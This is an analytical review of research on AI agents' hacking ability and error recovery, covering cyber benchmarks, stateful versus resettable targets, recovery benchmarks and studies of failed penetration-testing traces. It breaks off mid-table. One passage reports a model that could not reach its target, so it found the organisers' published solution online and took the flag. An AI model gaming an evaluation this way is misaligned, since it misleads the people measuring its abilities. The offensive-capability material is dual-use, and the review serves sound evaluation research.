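Combining benchmarks of different difficulty helps because some are still hard when others have become easy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index. According to the jc-aiwiki notes, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on this index (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI also has a software engineering index. Comparing the two indices for models released within a few months of each other would test whether coding ability predicts hacking ability,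 while greatly reducing the effect of release date.

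## When earlier mistakes stay in the environment

Most of the scores compared so far come from tests in which a failed attempt doesn't change the environment for the next one. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of software repair agents, the agent starts again with a clean copy of the project after a failed attempt. It also receives its previous patch and evidence of what went wrong, such as failed tests, error messages and timeouts. An intruder on a live network can't count on a clean restart or on being given this information.

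| | Repair benchmark | Live target |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the feedback | A test suite, which gives a clear pass or fail | The target itself, whose replies may be ambiguous or missing |
| What a mistake costs | One attempt and the computing it used | Possibly the account, the connection or the chance to stay unnoticed |
| Whether it can be undone | Yes, by restoring the code | Sometimes not |
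| Whether the target reacts | No | Yes, if it has automatic defences or people watching it |

SWE-bench gives the model less help than *FC-SWE*, because the model never sees the tests that decide whether its patch passes, but a bad patch still does no lasting harm. CTFs fall between these benchmarks and real operations. The agent has to interpret the target's replies, but the evaluator can reset the target, which usually does not react to the attack. Such reactions can matter a great deal. When *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added AI defenders to simulated networks, attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario.

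### One attempt or many

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that evaluators should measure success differently in stateful environments, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures, and resettable ones. They also count an environment as resettable if it exists in identical copies, like a program file on the attacker's own computer. They use pass@1 for stateful environments, where they assume the attacker gets one chance, and pass@k for resettable ones, where the attacker can keep trying.

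Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task. If the target can be reset after each failure, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the target cannot be reset and the agent gets only one attempt, its chance of success stays at 30%.

The 97% figure applies to a single task with a fixed 30% chance. An average of 30% across a whole benchmark may behave very differently. If an agent always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, ten attempts still give 30%. Most agents fall between these extremes. For averages over many tasks, Wei and colleagues cite a curve from earlier work on repeated attempts, which can be written as

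$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(-a\,k^{-b})$$

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to the results. A pass@1 of 30% makes a about 1.2. With b set to 0.5 for illustration, ten attempts would give about 68%, well short of 97%.

Wei and colleagues also found that an agent's CTF scores rose substantially with a modest amount of extra compute. They tested this only on CTFs, and used pass@1 on those same tasks to represent stateful environments. Pass@1 on a CTF probably overstates an agent's chances against a live target. It limits the agent to one run, but during that run the agent can often make many wrong guesses and lose only time. On a live system, the third wrong guess might lock the account.

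In other cases, assuming exactly one attempt may be too strict, because a failure can make the next attempt harder without ruling it out. If the first failure halved the second attempt's chance of success from 30% to 15%, the chance of succeeding within two attempts would be 40.5%, compared with 30% for one attempt and 51% for two independent attempts.

Scores from resettable environments are still relevant to live operations, because some of the work can be rehearsed on a copy. Wei and colleagues make this point about attackers who expect only one chance at the real target. On the defensive side, AISI staff spent two weeks using AI models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, and the models' wrong guesses did not put the live platform at risk.

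AISI owned the platform, so it could make a faithful copy. An outsider can copy only what they know about, and a copy would not show how the target's staff will respond. Rehearsal also can't make up for a difficult live step. If an operation needs two independent steps, one with a 97% chance of success after rehearsal and one with a 30% chance on the live system, it succeeds about 29% of the time.

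### Unclear replies

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking gives an attacker clear feedback because it is usually obvious whether they have obtained the hidden information. This reasonably describes the end of an operation, but feedback on the earlier steps can be much less clear.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) studied one kind of unclear reply using ordinary business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a bank transfer. In its main experiment, the agent's action succeeded but the confirmation never arrived, so the agent saw an error and could not tell whether the action had gone through. The experiment paired each of these runs with a normal run of the same task.

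Agents completed 83.5% of normal runs. On tasks they could complete normally, they succeeded only 46.7% of the time when the confirmation was lost. With a simple retry rule, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as charging a customer twice.

The damage from retrying depended on the target. Five of the twelve tasks had no protection against repeated requests, and retrying caused a duplicate in all 400 trials of those tasks. A database that blocked repeated changes had no duplicates. Three other services could recognise a repeated request if the agent's software labelled it, and with those labels agents had a 100% success rate on the tasks they could normally complete. A recovery score can therefore depend as much on the target's design as on the agent's skill. In a repair benchmark, by contrast, rerunning a test does no harm.

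These results are weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the surrounding software automatically retried failed actions up to three times. The main experiment also used two small Llama models, although Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between normal performance and recovery in newer commercial models.

Ordinary variation between runs also makes recovery harder to measure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) judges recovery by whether an agent ends in the same state as in its own fault-free run. But two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A different ending after a fault is therefore weak evidence that the fault caused it. Sah and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random seed for both runs in a pair.

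### Starting from a failed run

Counting errors in completed runs is a poor way to measure recovery. Snorkel AI's *coding agents dont need to be perfect they need to recover* reports that successful runs contained 2.09 errors per task and failed runs 2.71. Agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful runs, which Snorkel AI takes as evidence that recovery matters more than avoiding errors. This reasoning is partly circular, because an agent usually has to recover from its errors for a run to succeed. The errors in failed runs may also have been harder to fix.

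A more controlled approach is to start every agent from the same failed state. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the AI agent company Letta, did this using Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Letta ran a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, and kept the runs that failed. Five stronger models then took over from the states those runs had left behind. They succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start.

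The models also ranked differently on recovery than from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean-start score, 34.8%, but came third on recovery. GPT-5 came first on recovery but scored only 20.2% from a clean start, which the group's average implies was fourth of the five. o4-mini had the lowest clean-start score but recovered much better than GPT-4.1. These positions put the rank correlation between −0.6 and 0.1. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability, and the conference paper *Recovery-Bench* repeats this view. The results are consistent with that, but five models are too few to establish it.

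Some of the drop in success probably comes from the choice of tasks, because Recovery-Bench uses only tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed, and these are likely to be harder than average. If GPT-4o-mini had solved 10% of the tasks and the stronger models had solved all of those too, the stronger models' clean-start average on the remaining tasks would be about 18%. More than half of the drop would then come from removing the easy tasks.

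Letta also tried three versions of the inherited state, and the differences between them are less likely to be due to task selection. Models did best when they inherited only the changed environment, worse when they also got a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when they got the full record. The full record apparently did more harm than good. A list of past actions doesn't show which one was wrong, while the failed tests in *FC-SWE* at least point to a problem. An agent in the middle of a hacking run often has only its own record to work from.

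The Recovery-Bench scores are also old. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although its tasks differ from those Letta used. The best models score about 34% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which still leaves plenty of failed runs for building a new recovery test.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on their own failures. Six agents attempted 184 long desktop tasks, many involving several applications. The researchers collected 619 failed runs and identified the decisive mistake in each. They then restored the computer to its state between 0 and 25 steps after that mistake and had the same agent take over. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

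| Agent | Clean start | Recovery without hints | Recovery when told where the mistake was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0 | 21.7 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9 | 23.7 | 41.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.9 | 12.0 | 31.4 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Here the rank correlation between clean-start success and recovery without hints is 0.89, very different from Letta's result. The most likely reason is that these agents vary widely in general ability, as with coding and hacking scores. Their clean-start scores range from 5.1% to 85.0%, while none of Letta's models scored above 34.8%. However, Opus 4.8 recovered slightly more often than GPT 5.5, even though its clean-start score was 16 percentage points lower.

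The fall from 85.0% to 21.7% for GPT 5.5 also exaggerates the effect of inheriting a mistake. It had only 27 failed runs to take over, probably on unusually hard tasks. A fairer baseline would be its success rate on those tasks from a fresh start, which is likely to be well below 85%. Another useful control is to have agents take over partway through a run that has gone well. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a recovery benchmark for phone tasks, includes such starting points, with no error in 28 of its 100 saved states.

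### Finding the mistake and undoing it

Recovering on a desktop resembles program repair in that the agent has to find the fault before it can fix it. Hu and colleagues tested these steps separately by giving hints. Without hints, the three strongest agents together recovered from 18.0% of their failed states. Telling them that a mistake had occurred raised this to 24.3%, and telling them its location and type raised it to 36.8%. Sepidband and colleagues found a much larger benefit from giving a model the right files in SWE-bench. Skill at fault localization might therefore carry over to recovery, but neither study tested this.

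Agents often found the mistake but still failed to recover. When the mistake was in a different application from the one on screen, agents without hints went back to the right application in 33% of runs. Telling them the location raised this to 93%. With or without hints, agents recovered in only about one in ten of the runs where they went back to the right application. Most of these runs came from the three weaker agents, which struggled with the tasks even from a clean start.

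Recovery also became less likely the more steps the agent had taken since its mistake. GPT 5.5 recovered from 25.9% of the states immediately after a mistake, 14.3% of those 15 steps later, and none of those 20 steps later. None of the six agents recovered after 25 steps. By then, the agent could no longer see the screenshot from the time of the mistake, because it saw only the 20 most recent. The later states also contained more damage to repair, so lost memory may not explain the whole decline. The Cybench agent's memory was even shorter, at three exchanges.

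In the SecondChance experiment, Dokme and colleagues found that most models did not benefit from being told where a mistake was. The 12 models together corrected about 2% of errors without help, no more when told the location, and 11% when given detailed repair guidance. Each additional hint did help the strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, whose rate of complete recovery in telecom and banking tasks rose from 21% without help to 29% with the location and 34% with guidance. Weaker models may need to be told how to fix an error even when they know where it is.

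Some mistakes can't be corrected once the agent has made them. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs step by step to find when the error became impossible to correct. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and in all nine it was the mistaken action itself. In 14 others, the error could still be fixed at the end of the run. Better recovery could have helped in those 14 runs, but in the nine the agent needed to avoid the mistake.

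*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that 87.4% of runs can still be rescued on telecom tasks, but only 7.6% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The coding estimate depends heavily on how the researchers define a repair, so it does not show that coding errors are usually permanent. Still, differences this large would make recovery rates from different tests hard to compare.

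## What the records of failed hacking runs show

A score of zero doesn't show why an agent failed. One agent may repeat a useless approach until its budget runs out, while another never had the tool it needed, and only the first is clearly a failure to recover. Researchers can tell such cases apart by reading traces of the runs, and seven studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this for hacking agents. Their findings differ widely, partly because some label the original error, others the event that ended the run, and others the reason the agent never corrected the error.

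### Execution gaps and planning failures

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, tested five agents built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. The targets were 104 web challenges, 13 vulnerable machines and a simulated company network of five computers. Two researchers separately read the records of 40 failed runs from each agent, developed categories as they went, and settled disagreements by discussion.

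| Main cause of failure | Share of the 200 failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one approach | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and acting | 12% |
| Failing to connect the steps of an attack | 12% |

Deng and colleagues call the failures in the top two rows, 42% of the total, capability gaps. In these runs, the agent typically described a correct approach but could not carry it out. In the other 58%, the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same run but went about the task badly.

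Committing too early to one approach is the category closest to a failure to recover, which suggests that about 16% of failed runs were recovery failures. But the categories are not clearly separated. A run that failed because of bad syntax also includes the simplest kind of failed recovery, since the agent never corrected the command. And an agent that committed too early may not yet have had any sign that its approach was wrong.

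The main causes of failure varied with the length of the task. Capability gaps caused 68% of failures on the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps. Planning and memory problems caused 79% of failures on the company network, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps.

Deng and colleagues argue that better tools resolve capability gaps, but their check only partly supports this. Giving one agent the documentation it lacked raised its score on the web challenges from 27% to 38%. That removed about 15% of its failures, far fewer than 68%. The remaining failures may have required new tools rather than documentation, or the agent may have fixed one problem and then run into another that the label didn't cover.

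### How the runs ended

How a run ended is easier to establish than why it failed, because the scaffold records the ending. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the agent has to work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Of 852 failed runs, 50% ran out of budget, 25% ended when the agent gave up, 19% reached a limit on planning rounds, 4% ended in tool errors and 2% timed out or were stopped.

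Models differed widely from these averages. Codex, a version of GPT-5.3 specialised for code, gave up in 98% of its failures. Sonnet 4.5 ran out of budget in 95% of its failures, and Opus 4.5 had the highest share of failures ending in errors, at 37%. Codex also ran under four prompting methods, while most models ran under one. Judging by its solve rates, it accounts for roughly four-fifths of all runs in which a model gave up, so the overall give-up rate of 25% mostly reflects Codex.

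An agent that runs out of budget may have been stuck or making steady progress. To find out which, Benkraouda and colleagues reran the failures with looser limits. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge turned 14% of Opus 4.7's 28 failures and 10% of GPT-5's 29 into successes. Telling Codex to persist did the same for 15% of its 47. Most of the remaining runs used up the larger budget too or hit a different limit.

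They conclude that the agents lacked competence rather than resources. The benefit of extra resources may be even smaller than 10 to 15%, because the experiment did not test whether some of the rescued runs would also have succeeded if rerun without them. But two more dollars is a modest increase, and a much larger budget might have rescued more runs.

The agents mostly stalled on understanding the program. On the harder challenges, from NYU CTF Bench, they worked out the program's control flow (the order in which its parts run and the conditions that decide it) equally often in solved and unsolved runs. But they recognised the core algorithm in 76% of solved runs and 46% of unsolved ones, and worked out what a correct input must satisfy in 49% of solved runs and 19% of unsolved ones. The pattern was reversed on the easier picoCTF challenges, probably because agents could often get the flag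 without a full analysis.

Failed runs also repeated more commands, but this may not be a sign of poor adaptation. They lasted six to eight times as long as successful runs, so they had more chances to repeat something. An agent that doesn't understand a program may also repeat commands because it has little else to try, in which case the repetition didn't cause the failure.

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) draws the stronger conclusion that when agents are uncertain, they spend more without sufficiently revising their earlier hypotheses. The system gave agents 40 web targets at once. When an agent spent its budget on a target without success, the system could hand its notes to a new agent. With GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, solved targets took 1.2 to 1.9 agents on average, and unsolved ones took 3.8 to 9.3.

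The number of agents used cannot show that agents kept a wrong hypothesis. A new agent starts only after the previous one has failed, so unsolved targets necessarily use more agents. The averages for runs that reached a dead end followed the limit the researchers set: 8.1 and 9.3 agents with a limit of ten, 4.3 and 5.1 with a limit of seven, and 3.9 and 3.8 with a limit of four. Testing whether a wrong hypothesis persisted would require comparing the hypotheses of successive agents.

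Rani and colleagues also found no steady gain from larger budgets. As the budget per agent rose and the number of agents fell, GPT-5.2 solved 62.5%, 55% and 60% of the targets, and Opus 4.5 solved 25%, 25% and 37.5%. Because both limits changed at once, their separate effects are hard to isolate. It is also unclear what counted as solved, since GPT-5.2 found correct flags on only 7 of the 40 targets in the main results.

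### Missing knowledge or poor adaptation

Two studies of similar tasks reached nearly opposite conclusions about why agents fail. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 50 CTF tasks, and 207 attempts failed. Their system, CTFJudge, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare a summary of each run with an expert's solution, and it gave each failure one or more of 21 predefined labels. The most common label was a gap in knowledge or domain expertise, followed by failure to develop a working exploit and insufficient reconnaissance.

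Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, instead attribute failures to poor long-term planning, weak use of memory and not adapting after unsuccessful attempts. Their benchmark, DeepRed, gives partial credit for checkpoints taken from published solutions. Ten models each attempted ten vulnerable machines three times, with up to 60 steps per run. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average.

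Agents made most of their progress on DeepRed in the first 20 steps. After that, some kept repeating failed commands or started over several times, and others gave up early. These observations come from people who read a sample of 60 traces, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues don't report how many runs showed each problem. The slowdown after 20 steps could reflect poor error recovery or harder checkpoints, since early ones, such as identifying a service, are usually easier.

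Much of the disagreement may come from differences in method. A judge who has the expert solution can see which idea the agent lacked, and is likely to call the failure a knowledge gap. Someone reading the run step by step sees the agent trying the same thing repeatedly. Both descriptions can fit the same run, because an agent that doesn't know the right technique will keep using the ones it knows.

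CTFJudge gave failed and successful runs similar scores for reconnaissance and for understanding the vulnerability, but it scored failed runs much lower on exploitation method, efficiency and adaptability. This suggests that missing knowledge was not the only problem. If it were the main cause of failure, scores for understanding the vulnerability should have been lower too. However, CTFJudge had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its adaptability scores.

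Some failures fit neither explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute one, in a forensics task, to restrictions in the test environment. DeepSeek V3 correctly turned a file of numbers into an image of a QR code, but the restrictions prevented it from reading the code. It tried two different tools before stopping, and CTFJudge gave it 0.75 out of 1 for adaptability.

### Isolated errors and lasting weaknesses

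*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) treats recovery as a separate category. In two scenarios, agents attacked a simulated company network with no active defender. An expert supplied the list of subtasks in some runs, while the model planned for itself in others. The researchers chose the run with the most progress in each setting and asked five AI judges to identify its main bottleneck. An isolated error counted only if its cause persisted or it blocked a later step.

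The judges could choose recovery as the main bottleneck if the agent had useful evidence of failure but did not revise its strategy. They also judged separately whether the agent had adapted meaningfully. Switching tools or rewording a command while keeping the same failed assumption did not count as adapting.

The two questions gave very different results for the same runs. Of the 23 runs by the four main models, the judges' most common diagnosis of the main problem was planning in 11, execution in 6 and recovery in 2 (about 9%), with ties in the other 4. Yet 92 of the 115 individual judgments (80%) found no meaningful adaptation. Most agents whose main problem was planning or execution never meaningfully adapted either. The share of failures counted as "failures to recover" therefore depends on which question the researchers asked.

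The 80% figure draws on five judgments of each run, which are not independent observations, and the judges may share the same biases. At least four of the five judges agreed on the main bottleneck in only 12 of the 23 runs. The sample also contains only each model's best run in each setting, including at least one that reached its objective, so it is a poor guide to how often typical runs go wrong.

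The software framework around the agent often contributed to the problem. After each action, a validator using the same model as the agent decided whether the action had worked. It sometimes wrongly accepted the creation of a file as proof that a command had succeeded, which gave the agent little reason to look for an error. Across all 29 runs with a full set of judgments, 124 of 145 judgments (86%) attributed the problem at least partly to the validator or another part of the framework.

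The judges also reported unsupported assumptions about the target in 88 of the 145 judgments (61%). In a recurring example, the agent assumed that a login for one part of the network would work in another, and tried different tools when it didn't. Benkraouda and colleagues report that Nishizaka and colleagues found similar problems when they hand-labelled three commercial agents' failures on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles. Two of the four weaknesses Nishizaka and colleagues identified were trusting observations too readily and persisting with a plan.

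### Recovery in successful runs

Looking only at failed runs gives a misleading picture of how well agents recover from errors, because it excludes runs in which an agent recovered well. Suppose one agent makes a serious error in 100 runs and corrects it in 90, while another makes a serious error in 10 runs and never corrects it. Both would have 10 failed runs with an uncorrected error, although their recovery rates are 90% and 0%.

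Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) also examined successes in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*. Six models made 1,435 attempts at 240 CTF challenges and obtained 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of the flags, the traces showed that the agent had first executed an attack. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers confirmed. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because the flag was exposed in the environment. Only 17 flags came from recall or outside sources.

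In one unsupported success, Opus 4.8 could not reach the target because of a network fault, so it found the competition organisers' published solution online and took the flag from there. The agent adapted to an obstacle, but this is no evidence that it could have recovered from a failed attack.

Agents also backtracked in some genuine solves. Milner and colleagues divided each run into standard phases, from gathering information to exploiting the target and beyond. In genuine solves, on average, about 80% of the moves between phases went forward and the rest went back. Some of the backward moves were probably recoveries, but an agent may also go back to gather more information as part of a sound plan. Snorkel AI counted corrected errors in successful runs on coding tasks, but none of the seven studies does this for hacking runs.

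Individual successes do show recovery. In one of the runs that Lohrasbi and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 abandoned a method that kept failing for a different one and completed the objective. In CTFExplorer, the sixth agent in a chain solved a target that the previous five had failed to solve. A separate model had reviewed the failed attempts and suggested the kind of approach that worked, so the whole system deserves credit, not just the sixth agent.

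### How reliable the labels are

The seven studies checked their labels in very different ways.

| Study | Records analysed | Source of the labels | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 200 failed runs | Two researchers | Discussion, with no agreement rate reported |
| Benkraouda and colleagues | 852 failed runs | Logs for how runs ended; rules and an AI judge for progress | A researcher agreed with 53 of 60 AI judgments |
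| Shao and colleagues | 207 unsolved attempts | One AI judge | No human check reported |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | 300 runs | An AI summariser and an AI judge | Compared with human labels on 60 runs |
| Rani and colleagues | 240 outcomes on individual targets | Counts of agents and steps | No reading of hypotheses at scale |
| Lohrasbi and colleagues | 29 selected runs | Five AI judges | Agreement between judges only |
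| Milner and colleagues | 1,056 flags | Two AI judges, plus people for unclear cases | Researchers agreed with 93.5% of genuine and 86.7% of undemonstrated solves in a sample |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues show how much the choice of AI judge can matter. Human raters agreed well with one another about which checkpoints an agent had reached. Agreement between these raters and 12 combinations of summarising model and judging model ranged from −0.33 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All four combinations that used Grok 4.1 Fast to summarise the traces scored below zero, probably because the summaries lost or distorted the evidence.

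Those labels concerned fairly concrete events, such as whether the agent had recovered a password. Whether an agent "meaningfully adapted" is harder to judge, and no study compared AI and human labels on that question. The labels most relevant to recovery are therefore the least checked in the table, and the best-validated ones cover progress and where flags came from.

The three studies' failure categories also cannot be combined, because Deng and colleagues' table assigns each failure one main cause, CTFJudge allows several, and *Reveree* records how a run ended. The same run could count as "committing too early" in one study, "knowledge gap" in another and "out of budget" in the third. No category covers the opposite of committing too early, which is finding the right idea and then abandoning it. Bouchari and colleagues saw this mistake on web challenges.

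### Which failures repair skill might prevent

None of these studies compared agents' repair scores with the ways the agents failed, so the last column of this table is an inference from the tasks in repair benchmarks.

| Kind of failure | How common it was | Likely benefit of repair skill |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed commands and broken scripts | Up to 26% of failures in Deng and colleagues; main bottleneck in 6 of 23 runs in Lohrasbi and colleagues | Substantial |
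| Misunderstanding a program | Main difficulty on the harder challenges in Benkraouda and colleagues | Some, although repair models can usually read the source code |
| Missing security knowledge | Most frequent label in Shao and colleagues | Little |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% of failures in Deng and colleagues | Little, except perhaps from long repair tasks |
| Keeping a failed approach or assumption | 16% of failures in Deng and colleagues; no meaningful adaptation in 80% of judgments in Lohrasbi and colleagues | Limited |

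Program repair and hacking overlap most clearly in fixing malformed commands and broken scripts. These errors caused at most 26% of the failures in Deng and colleagues' sample. The true share is lower because that category also includes missing tools, which debugging can't fix. Repair skill probably matters more on short web challenges, where capability gaps were the main cause of failure, than on longer attacks across a network.

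Program repair is a weaker test of choosing when to abandon an approach, because the bug is known to have a fix and discarding a bad patch loses little. There is some overlap, since a repair model may still have to revise a false belief about the bug's cause. But Arimbur's results suggest that models are worse at revising false beliefs than at fixing errors that the error message identifies.

Codex's results in *Reveree* fit this division. Under the standard prompt, it reached more stages of the reverse-engineering process than any other model (62.1% on average) but had the lowest solve rate (44.7%). Benkraouda and colleagues read some of its traces and found that it wrote working scripts and used its tools well, but often failed to combine the results into a flag. A model with strong coding skills but weaker judgement about what to do next would behave this way.

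GPT-5.3 Codex is only one model, however, and its lead over Sonnet 4.5 in stages reached was less than a percentage point. The study also includes no general-purpose version of GPT-5.3, so it cannot show whether specialising in code caused the pattern. Codex's tendency to give up does not fully explain the pattern, because most of its failed runs still failed when the researchers told it to keep going.

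## An experiment built to isolate recovery

Researchers who label traces can only guess which failed runs would have succeeded with better recovery. An experiment can test this more directly by controlling what goes wrong and recording what the agent does next. *Beyond End-to-End Success*, an August 2026 paper, tried this on small, purpose-built hacking tasks. Its results show more about the difficulty of measuring recovery than about how well agents recover.

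### Why final success cannot measure recovery

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of them necessary, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and corrects half of its errors. It gets past each step with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, so it finishes the task with probability 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. An agent that gets each step right 97.5% of the time and never corrects an error also finishes 60% of the time. In general, if p is the chance of getting a step right, r the chance of correcting an error and n the number of steps, then

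$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

The success rate depends only on the error rate multiplied by the share of errors left uncorrected. An agent that errs on 10% of steps and corrects three-quarters of its errors would therefore also score 60%, and final scores would not distinguish it from the other two, even with more runs. The difference between them could matter a great deal on a live network, where some errors can't be undone.

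The 50% correction rate was an illustrative assumption. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents corrected 66 of 201 errors (32.8%) on web tasks without outside help. At that rate, an agent with 95% reliability per step would finish the 20-step task about half the time.

The formula assumes that each step's outcome is independent of earlier ones and that a corrected error leaves no damage behind, but in practice errors cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed long runs in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Hard tasks probably account for some of the difference, since they produce more errors throughout a run. But errors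 also seem to cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model did better when it could see fewer of its previous turns, and so fewer of its mistakes.

It is less clear how this affects success on longer tasks. One model in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) solved 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2%. But in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord argues from METR's data that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. He had earlier proposed a constant failure rate in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, and now thinks it underestimates success on very long tasks. Assuming a constant failure rate is therefore a poor way to forecast any particular agent's success.

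Even without the independence assumption, final success doesn't measure recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as being on track, containing an uncorrected error, or having failed for good. In its illustration, an agent on track has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of correcting an outstanding error, about 60% survive. An agent that never recovers would survive about as often if its error rate were about 0.6% per step.

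### Checkpoints and matched messages

*Beyond End-to-End Success* divides each task into checkpoints to measure more than final success. The evaluator credits a checkpoint only when the trace contains evidence for it, such as a service's reply, so attempting the right action isn't enough. One checkpoint in each task marks exposure, the point at which the agent can first use the tested ability. If a task can't be solved without reaching exposure, its success rate is the share of runs that reach exposure multiplied by the success rate among those runs.

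The main task tests whether an agent can reuse information. The agent has to find a value the environment generated, complete several other actions, and then use the value to get the final result. In the first 15 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value 6 times and succeeded in 5 of those runs. In 9 of its 10 failures it never found the value, so those failures provide no evidence about reuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the value and succeeded in all 15 of its runs.

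An earlier task shows that final scores can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find a secret and use it later, and it succeeded in 4 of 5 runs on a short version and 2 of 5 on a long one. The long version also required the agent to find an additional route to the target. All five long runs found the secret, but only two found the route, and both of those used the secret correctly. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the agent forgot the secret.

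Recovery-Bench guarantees exposure by starting every agent from a failed run. In this experiment, the agent must reach exposure by itself, which is more natural but makes success rates after exposure harder to compare. If a weak model reaches exposure only on its best runs, its success rate among those runs will overstate its ability.

Checkpoints show where runs stop but not why. To test a suspected cause, the researchers ran the same generated task three times, once with a helpful message, once with an uninformative one, and once with none. The two messages had the same length and number of lines, and arrived at the same point in the run. Comparing those two runs separates the effect of the information from the effect of interrupting the agent.

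### Two tests of adaptation

Two of the paper's four tasks concern adaptation directly. Strategy Recovery gives the agent a preferred strategy and a fallback that takes six actions. The preferred strategy works in the control version but fails in the other two, with a clear message in one and an ambiguous message in the other, so the agent has to switch to the fallback.

All 30 runs succeeded, across both Gemini 2.5 models and all three versions. This is evidence that the models could switch strategies on a simple task with a workable alternative, but it cannot show which model was better at switching or that either would always recover. If the runs were evenly divided, each model faced a failed strategy only ten times, and a model that recovers 80% of the time would have about an 11% chance of recovering all ten times.

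Tests that every agent fails are just as uninformative, and some measures make them look reliable. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) examines benchmarks that restart agents from a saved point and check whether repeated runs agree on the best next action. If every action fails, all of them score zero, and the runs agree almost perfectly even though no agent recovers.

In the other task, Ambiguous-Outcome Adaptation, the preferred strategy gives an unclear result. In one version, the strategy works if the agent checks and tries again. In another, the result stays unclear no matter how often the agent returns to the strategy. Comparing the two should show whether agents know when to retry and when to give up, but the versions differ only if the agent goes back to the strategy.

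None of the 20 runs reached the second unclear result that the comparison needed. Agents generally abandoned the preferred strategy after the first unclear result. Eighteen runs succeeded, including every run that reached the first unclear result, so moving on worked well here. The other two, both by Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed before that point. The runs therefore don't show whether an agent would retry sensibly if it had no easy alternative.

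Researchers who plant errors in a run have a similar problem. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,191 runs of customer-service tasks with planted errors, such as a booking system that reports a change it has not made. An agent ignores contrary evidence only if it saw that evidence before relying on the false report. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the planted error and contrary evidence appeared at some point, but the evidence came before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of them. Counting all 44 as failures to heed available evidence would overstate the number of such failures more than twofold.

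### The bottleneck moves

The reuse task produced much clearer results. The researchers first tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash at the reuse stage by reminding it of the value it had found. Both runs got far enough to receive their message in only 2 of 5 matched pairs, and in those two, the agent succeeded with or without the reminder, so the researchers moved the help earlier. Judging from traces, the agent seemed to be confusing two kinds of service on the target, so they wrote a new message explaining which was which. It did not reveal the value, where to find it or how to use it.

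They then ran 92 new instances of the task under each of the three conditions, in a version with eight actions between finding the value and using it. Later they repeated the study with Gemini 3.7 Flash, keeping the task and messages the same. The table leaves out runs that crashed because of faults in the test software.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
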